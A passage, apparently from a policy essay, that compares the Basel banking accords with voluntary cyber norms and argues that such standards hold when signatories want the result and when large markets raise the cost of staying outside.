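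Basel may have succeeded partly because bank supervisors generally want safer banks, and the standards gave them an argument to use against their own banks and finance ministries. Governments that follow the cyber norms must restrain their own intelligence agencies, which few want to do unless their rivals do the same. A voluntary rule is much easier to keep when the people who sign it also want the result. This cannot fully explain Basel's success, though, because Japan had reason to resist the first accord, and governments worried about their banks' profits caused many of the delays since 2023.

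The private cost was also partly a result of government policy. In 1987 the United States and Britain used access to their markets to make staying outside more expensive, and for a time in the 2020s the prospect of a looser American rule made complying more expensive. The same voluntary standard can therefore gain or lose force depending on the policy of the country with the largest market.
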